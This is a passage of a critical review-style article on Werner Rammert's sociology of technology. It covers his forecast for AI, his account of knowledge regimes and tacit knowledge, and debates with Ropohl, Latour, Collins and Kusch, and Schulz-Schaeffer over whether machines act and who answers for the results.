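Socionics (*Sozionik*) was a German research field that used sociological concepts to build systems of cooperating software agents. Its models included markets, auctions and the scientific community, which produces new knowledge without a predetermined common goal or a central authority to assign tasks. Rammert sees an important difference between these models and the programs, because people rely on non-explicit knowledge when they cooperate and one cannot assume that software agents have any.

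He does expect a new kind of knowledge to develop between users and agents, which he calls "interactivity knowledge" (*Interaktivitäts-Wissen*). His example is a person using a program to translate Chinese into German, another case of distributed action. He also asks whether such systems work well because their designers copied social mechanisms so perfectly, or because users willingly adapt to bad software. Tests of the software alone cannot answer this question.

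### The forecast about artificial intelligence

In the title of Chapter 10, Rammert predicts that the future of artificial intelligence will be "embodied – distributed – hybrid" (*verkörpert – verteilt – hybrid*). The words correspond to ideas in the 2000 paper. The Dreyfus brothers held that knowledge is embodied in practices and perception. Distributed systems replace one central program with many cooperating agents, and hybrid systems include their human users. The subtitle of Chapter 11 describes a related change, from commanding anonymous computing servants to interactivity with personal agents.

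By 2026 the forecast had proved right about distributed and hybrid systems. Developers were running teams of agents that divided up a task and checked one another's work, and people were instructing and correcting these agents in ordinary language. The forecast was less accurate about embodiment. The most capable general systems were language models without bodies, trained mainly on text, and robot makers then began to use such models to control machines. This is awkward for a theory in which text is only packaged information, because the models learned from text many rules of style and conversation that nobody had stated. Rammert could answer that people with bodies and shared practices wrote the texts, and that other people corrected the models' answers during training. That is true, but it makes embodiment necessary only for producing the training material, which is much less than the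 forecast suggests.

### When scientists disagree

Chapter 12 is about what lay people can learn when scientists argue over high technologies. Rammert holds that lay knowledge widens the perspectives in debates led by experts, and he connects this with Dewey's idea of democratic publics. For Dewey, a public consists of people affected by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings. He compared them to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

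If knowledge is competence, the wearer of a device has knowledge too. People who live with a technology know how it fits into their day, while its designers may never have lived with it. An open dispute can also bring out assumptions that experts leave unspoken as long as they agree. But wearers cannot feel a harm that appears only in statistics, such as a slightly higher risk of cancer, so they depend on experts to detect it.

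### Two regimes of knowledge production

The last chapter is about societies that rely on research for their prosperity. According to *Zwei Paradoxien einer Wissenspolitik* (2002), a working paper with almost the same title, scientific institutions increasingly coordinate their work to serve economic innovation and national wealth, and less to serve the older ideals of scientific insight and higher education.

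Rammert distinguishes two regimes of knowledge production, or ways of dividing up the work and combining the results. The table follows his English paper on the same theme, *Two Styles of Knowing and Knowledge Regimes* (Rammert 2004).

| | Functional specialization | Fragmental distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Separate disciplines, companies and state bodies | Mixed groups that each combine several kinds of knowledge |
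| What coordinates it | Markets for patents and licences, standard procedures | Networks and trust |
| Course of an innovation | Discovery, invention and marketing in sequence | Parallel work with constant exchange |
| Who judges quality | Peers from one discipline | Experts from several fields |

Rammert's examples of the first regime are chemistry and mechanical engineering. A large chemical company would keep a research department that followed university science and turned discoveries into products. In biotechnology, by contrast, university departments, start-ups, patent lawyers and pharmaceutical corporations work on the same project. Universities found companies and companies do basic research, so each partner takes on some of the others' work. Rammert calls this pattern "fragmental" because similar mixtures recur in many places, although some, like Silicon Valley, set the standard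 that others imitate.

In the 2002 paper, he places this in a general theory of society. Clans and tribes divide into similar units, empires divide into ranks, and modern societies divide into specialised spheres such as science and the economy. Fragmental differentiation would be a fourth type. His evidence is much narrower, coming mainly from studies of laboratories, companies and innovation networks. In 2004, Rammert is more careful. He does not assume a change of epoch, and he says the new regime exists alongside the older one. He concedes that engineers have perhaps always worked across disciplines, and he leaves open whether the pattern belongs only to young industries, in which case biotechnology will eventually resemble chemistry. He took the idea up again as co-editor of Passoth and Rammert (2015), in *Fragmentale Differenzierung und die Praxis der Innovation*.

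### The two paradoxes

Rammert's first paradox is about linking knowledge from separate fields. Partners in an innovation are useful to one another because they know different things and judge by different standards. They need some common ground to work together, but too much would remove the differences that made the cooperation worthwhile.

This is a difficulty, but not a contradiction. Rammert cites the historian Peter Galison, who described "trading zones" in which scientists from different fields communicate in a kind of pidgin, a simplified language for a limited purpose. People who speak a pidgin keep their mother tongue, so partners can coordinate without becoming alike, as long as somebody pays for the meetings, mediators and time this takes.

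The second paradox concerns the use of knowledge that stays implicit. Companies and states want explicit knowledge because they can patent it, calculate with it or put it into software. Yet every new formula or program requires people who know how to read it, run it and interpret the result. Rammert calls this the "circle of explicitation", in which making knowledge explicit creates new tacit knowledge and increases its importance. He rejects the idea that one kind shrinks as the other grows.

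Rammert takes from Polanyi the logical point that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable." If applying a rule required another explicit rule, that rule would need a third, and nobody could ever begin. So some non-explicit knowledge always remains. But the regress does not show that the amount of such knowledge grows, and Rammert offers no way of measuring it. He also counts as tacit knowing the routines of people who have no access to the specialists' explicit knowledge. This includes both skill and ignorance, as with a driver who brakes safely without understanding the brake program.

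The importance of unspoken knowledge has a simpler, economic explanation. Once competitors can cheaply copy the explicit part of knowledge, which company profits depends on the part that is hard to copy. Economists whom Rammert cites argue along these lines that companies must build certain skills because they cannot buy them. He also accepts that some unspoken knowledge could be put into words with enough time and money. What he calls a paradox is therefore a permanent limit on what can be made explicit, combined with the ordinary scarcity of knowledge that is hard to copy.

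Rammert distinguishes two styles of dealing with the limit. In "explicitation", people turn knowledge into standard packages that they trade or process. In "exploration", they keep explicit and tacit knowledge together through shared practice, trial and informal contact. For instance, molecular biologists who want to bring a discovery to market also need to know how to organise a laboratory and judge the chances of different claims. Rammert's other example, Craig Venter's work on the human genome, is less convincing. He assigns it to exploration because Venter searched for patterns intuitively, but Venter did so with a complicated computer program, which is a highly explicit method.

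### A policy of diversity

Rammert bases his policy recommendations on the idea that knowledge, unlike a car, gains value as more people use it and as their uses become more varied. He therefore wants governments to preserve the diversity of knowledge as well as increase its quantity, and to leave room for different groups to learn together. This means maintaining the disciplines, supporting innovation networks and opening them even to opponents, and holding workshops between experts and citizens. He also advises against a single timetable, and suggests a cycle of fifty years for reorganising a discipline, fifteen for a research field that crosses disciplines, five for products and one for marketing knowledge.

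The advice is sensible as a warning against managing research like car production, but it is less helpful to an official who must decide whether a funded project should document its methods in full. Rammert admits in the 2000 paper that theory cannot specify when further formalisation does more harm than good.

Rammert's two aims can also conflict. Networks that run on trust and unspoken rules are easiest for existing members to work in, while the citizens and opponents he wants to admit often depend on written procedures to get in. For these newcomers, the benefit of making a rule explicit may outweigh what is lost.

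## Rival views and the book's reception

### Ropohl and the limits of technology

The German philosopher of technology Günter Ropohl criticised Rammert's 2007 book in *Technikbegriffe zwischen Äquivokation und Reflexion* ("Concepts of Technology between Equivocation and Reflection", 2010). He compares three definitions of technology, which in his view are neither true nor false, only more or less useful. The narrow definition covers only artefacts. The philosopher Friedrich Dessauer defended it by arguing that a person's skill disappears with the person. The wide definition, which Ropohl finds in Max Weber, covers skilled routines in any field, from techniques of prayer to erotic technique. Ropohl prefers a middle definition, which limits technology to useful artificial objects, the actions and institutions that produce them, and the actions in which people use them.

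He rejects the wide definition because it takes in all human action and often loses sight of the artefact. *Allgemeine Technologie* ("General Technology"; Ropohl 2011), the latest version of a book from 1979, begins with the problems that best support this view. Industry leaves waste that nature cannot break down and uses up raw materials, and assembly lines can make work worse for the people on them. These problems come from making and using physical things. Rhyme schemes cause none of them, so leaving such schemes out of the definition does little harm to efforts to assess or regulate technology.

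Rammert had already noted Ropohl's restriction in 1999. In the first preface to the book, he attributes the "reified" view of technology to modern machinery, a focus on production and people's everyday attention to visible devices. This may explain why people think of technology as objects, but it does not show that they are wrong to. His account of carrier media gives him a better reply. When a calculating machine replaces a clerk who added up columns in his head, only the machine is technology under Ropohl's definition. Under Rammert's, the clerk's scheme was already technical, so a researcher can ask what it gains and loses when it moves to a new carrier. By Ropohl's own test of usefulness, Rammert's wide concept seems better for studying automation and Ropohl's middle one for studying waste. Many of Rammert's examples are technology under both definitions, since the surgeon uses a scalpel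 and the shoveller uses a shovel.

Ropohl and Rammert are closer on how people and things work together. Ropohl describes persons, organisations and societies as "action systems", and artefacts as systems that transform, transport or store matter, energy or information. In his account, people and artefacts divide up the work and so form a sociotechnical system. He recognises this idea in Rammert's book and grants that the book adds substance to his own definition.

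Ropohl dislikes some of Rammert's vocabulary. To him a medium is normally a carrier of information, and he remarks that, apart from Rammert, only parapsychologists call people media. This objection fails because Rammert uses the word for any loosely coupled elements that can take on a form. Ropohl's more serious objection is to *Agentur*, Rammert's German word for "agency", which he thinks credits technology with an independent capacity to act. In his view, people can only transfer parts of their action to things.

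Ropohl wrote in 2005 that artefacts cannot set goals of their own and therefore only contribute (*mitwirken*) to human action. But distributed action consists of such partial contributions, and Rammert says that artefacts "act along" (*mithandeln*). It is hard to find a fact about an autopilot on which the two would disagree. They do disagree about software agents that work with programmed beliefs and goals, since the joint chapter allows these to act intentionally within narrow limits.

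### Latour's even-handed description

Bruno Latour, the best-known advocate of actor-network theory, thinks it is a mistake to assume beforehand that people act and things merely have effects. He and his colleague Michel Callon describe people and things in the same terms and call anything that makes a difference an "actant".

Latour's main argument is about substitution. He suggests finding out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do without it. Somebody would have to keep shutting the door if it had no automatic closer, and a hotelier would have to keep reminding guests to hand in their keys if the keys had no heavy weights attached. If reminding a guest counts as action, a researcher who stops using that word once the weight replaces the reminders will overlook that the same work is still being done.

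Rammert accepts much of Latour's approach. Like Latour, he starts from mixed activities and admits every possible participant to the analysis, and in the 2016 preface he calls Latour a "sparring partner". They disagree over the differences between participants that appear during an interaction. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer complain that actor-network theory cannot distinguish a key weight from even the simplest software agent that reacts to its surroundings, because both make a difference. From reading Callon and Latour's case studies, they also suspect that the theory sometimes requires researchers to assume the agency of things, which they then report as a finding.

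A defender of Latour can reply that symmetry is a rule for beginning an inquiry, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer concede that Callon and Latour intend it this way. A researcher who starts without a ranking may still discover that the guest argued about the key while the weight only hung from it. This is a good answer for a single case, but comparing many cases requires common categories, which the three levels of action supply. However, Giddens devised the criteria for human beings, so a researcher who uses the levels measures machines by their resemblance to people. This favors people from the start, which Latour wanted to avoid.

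### Collins and Kusch on what machines can copy

Harry Collins's study of the laser is among Rammert's best evidence about knowledge, but Collins disagrees with him about action. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish behaviour, which is observable bodily movement, from action, which is intended behaviour, and they argue that machines only behave.

Collins and Kusch then have to explain why machines so often look like actors. They call some human actions "mimeomorphic", meaning that people try to perform them with the same movements every time, like a worker who mounts wheel after wheel on a production line. The worker is still acting, because he could move differently and chooses not to. An onlooker cannot see that choice, so a machine that copies the movements seems to act too. Other actions, such as cycling in traffic, are "polymorphic" and have no fixed movements to copy.

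Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer find the result unsurprising and not very informative, because it is already contained in the premise that machines merely behave. They see the same fault in actor-network theory, which starts from the opposite premise. They also think the choice between fixed algorithm and meaningful action is too stark, since it leaves out programs that learn from earlier exchanges.

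The charge of circularity is only half right. The definition implies that machines cannot act, but it does not imply that machines can take over only those actions that people always perform in the same way. That second claim is open to evidence, and evidence from traffic and conversation has now refuted it. Language models can converse, though people do not converse by repeating a fixed sequence of words. Collins and Kusch still have the distinction itself, which no better machine can refute. It remains useful because a friend who promises to come at eight and an actor who says the same line on stage make the same sounds, but the difference matters to someone waiting for the friend.

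### Schulz-Schaeffer on interpretation and delegation

Rammert's co-author Schulz-Schaeffer (2008) later took up the agency of machines alone. *Deutung und Delegation* ("Interpretation and Delegation") traces that agency to people, who transfer to machines both their way of interpreting a social situation and tasks they used to perform themselves.

People often read social situations into their dealings with machines. In one online survey, nearly two thirds of respondents, most of them experienced users, said they had insulted or shouted at their computer. In 2003 a Colorado man shot his laptop four times because it kept crashing, then hung it on the wall of his bar like a hunting trophy. Few users would say, on reflection, that a laptop has intentions. Schulz-Schaeffer explains such reactions by the resemblance of the whole situation to one between people. Someone who is let down by another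 person at a bad moment reproaches that person for not wanting to help, and the angry user extends this reproach to the device until he notices what he is doing.

This explanation improves on Collins and Kusch's, because a crashing laptop is not copying any human action. It also fits the case of Julia, a program that played a hockey-loving young woman in online role-playing games. Many of the less experienced players took her for human. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer report that users may treat such programs as partners even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

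Delegation depends on what Schulz-Schaeffer calls "produced selectivity", meaning that a machine's designers have arranged its parts or program so that it does one thing rather than another. This is why it makes sense to say that a device has malfunctioned, but not that a river has. Max Weber held that a machine has only the meaning people give it when they build and use it. Schulz-Schaeffer agrees, but adds that part of this meaning passes into the device and makes its operations meaningful in themselves.

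Schulz-Schaeffer uses the example of a traffic light that replaces a police officer directing cars with arm signals. Drivers respond to the light as they did to the officer, and an officer steps in again when it breaks down. He concludes that people have delegated the whole meaningful action to the light, whereas Collins and Kusch hold that people delegate only the movements. Schulz-Schaeffer sets aside the officer's other duties, such as punishing offenders.

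The argument is a little too broad because it also applies to a printed stop sign. Somebody designed the sign to give drivers the same instruction an officer would, but hardly anyone would say that it acts. Schulz-Schaeffer could answer that the traffic light changes by itself, while the sign does not operate. His argument would then depend more on the light's operation than on its meaning.

The subtitle of his paper calls the agency of technology a "double phenomenon of attribution". This is less of a retreat than it sounds from the joint chapter to the view that machines are only taken to act. The chapter had already held that all action, including human action, ultimately rests on attribution, and that some attributions have become so conventional that people treat them as observable properties. The 2008 paper does change the basis for the attribution. It does not use the three levels,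 largely leaves advanced programs in the background, and treats an ordinary traffic light as a sufficient example.

### Whether acting requires intention

The traffic light is a convenient example for comparing all five views. Only the last entry in this table comes from the theory's own author, and the other four apply rival theories to his example.

| View | What the light does | Who or what acts |
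|---|---|---|
| Ropohl | Performs part of the task of directing traffic | The people who install, run and obey it |
| Latour | Stops cars, as the officer did | The light, along with many others |
| Collins and Kusch | Reproduces the officer's signals as mere behaviour | People only |
| Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer | Brings about a change, with few or no options | The light, on the lowest level or just above it |
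| Schulz-Schaeffer | Takes over a meaningful signal | The light, as a delegate |

Ropohl, Collins and Kusch all make intention a condition of acting, which fits ordinary usage. If a stranger pushes someone into a shelf and a vase breaks, the person who was pushed has not done anything. But if making a difference is enough for acting, as it is for Latour, that person acts as much as the stranger does. The lowest level of Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's joint chapter has the same difficulty. They can exclude the case only by pointing out that nobody treats such a fall as an action, so here too they have to rely on convention.

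The lower two levels mostly describe machines, not just people's descriptions of them. When euro notes came in, for example, an unconverted ticket machine could not accept them, whatever passengers thought of it. The top level is mixed, because it also covers behaviour to which somebody else merely ascribes an intention. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer give a court case as an extreme example, because the ascription there reveals more about the agency of the people who make it.

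They nevertheless hold that the idea of an actor is a historical product. People first credited gods with the full power to act, and only in modern times ordinary individuals. The boundary of who counts as a full actor still moves. For example, until the 1970s, German criminal law did not recognise that a mental illness without a physical cause could remove a person's guilt.

The legal example supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. The reform changed whom courts could blame, but patients presumably behaved the same way before and after it. The example therefore shows that conventions of blame vary, but it does not settle whether action itself depends on convention.

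### Who answers for the result

Ropohl reserves action to people partly for practical reasons. He rejects the idea that technology follows its own laws and controls people, and he insists that people should in principle be able to master what they have made. If only people set goals, they alone can be held responsible for what happens. A theory that distributes action among pilots, programs and airlines might divide the blame so widely that nobody has to accept any.

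Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer expect the opposite. They think talk of machine agency helps people see the right balance between humans and machines without giving up human freedom. They suggest that treating flying as distributed action can lead investigators to see responsibility as distributed over networks. One could then ask how much room any arrangement leaves for human intervention and how well it copes with disturbances.

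This clearly helps in finding causes. Suppose a traffic light shows green in both directions and two cars collide. A close account of the sensors, the controller and the maintenance schedule will lead to the right people sooner than the words "technical failure". But it will not settle how the manufacturer, the city and the repair firm should share the damages, because causing something is different from answering for it. The joint chapter's comparison with companies does not help much either. A company can answer for its conduct because it owns property and can pay a fine, but the light's controller cannot.

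Delegation suggests a simpler rule, that people share responsibility for a delegated task only with someone who could have objected to it, as an employer does with an employee. The traffic light could not object, so responsibility stays with those who delegated the task. Schulz-Schaeffer does not draw this conclusion, but it would let him call the light an agent without using it as an excuse. Ropohl could agree with him on this point.

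### Reviews and influence

Some of the criticism was aimed at an earlier book, the 2002 volume *Können Maschinen handeln?* ("Can Machines Act?"), which Rammert edited with Schulz-Schaeffer and in which the joint chapter first appeared. The sociologists Hubert Knoblauch and Bernt Schnettler wrote in 2004 that its term *Handlungsträgerschaft*, roughly "being the bearer of an action", had no particular advantage over "ability to act". Schulz-Schaeffer defends the term because people often treat a device as acting without crediting it with abilities or intentions. In 2005 Ropohl called the whole question "absurd" and accused younger German sociologists of technology of adopting actor-network theory uncritically. Schulz-Schaeffer replies that Ropohl's evidence does not support this accusation. The accusation does not fit the joint chapter, which criticises the theory at length.

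Less is known about the reviews of the 2007 book. In the second edition, Rammert quotes a "sceptical reviewer" who called it an ambitious outline of sociotechnological theory, an instructive overview and a remarkable synthesis. He names neither the reviewer nor the journal, so the praise is known only through him, and readers cannot tell what the reviewer was sceptical about. Ropohl's 2010 essay gives a better idea of what a critic thought of the book, although only a few paragraphs discuss it.

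Rammert has a firm place in German sociology of technology. A German survey of leading authors in science and technology studies gives him his own chapter, alongside Donna Haraway, Andrew Pickering, and Pinch and Bijker. The chapter's title presents him as an opponent of both technical and social reductions. His inclusion is evidence of his standing as an author, which rests on much more than this one book.

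In the 2016 preface, Rammert writes that scholars of media and theatre took an interest in his concept of technicization, and that his ideas led to cooperation with computer scientists, interface designers and roboticists. He also says his concepts appear in two volumes from acatech, the German engineering academy, and in the wording of a research ministry programme on human-technology interaction in an ageing society.

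The claim about acatech is true in a modest sense. One of the volumes, *Technologisches Wissen* ("Technological Knowledge"; Kornwachs 2010), includes a chapter by Rammert on the pragmatics of technical knowledge. The academy evidently wanted his contribution, but his chapter does not show that engineers adopted his concepts. For the ministry programme, he cites a 2014 study of autonomy and control by Bruno Gransche and colleagues rather than the programme's text, so the evidence that he influenced its wording is mainly his own statement.

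An English book, *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, followed in 2025. Booksellers list *Technik – Handeln – Wissen* as its original, which suggests that it is a translation. But its title refers to the subject of only one of the German book's three parts, and booksellers' listings are weak evidence of how much of the text is new.
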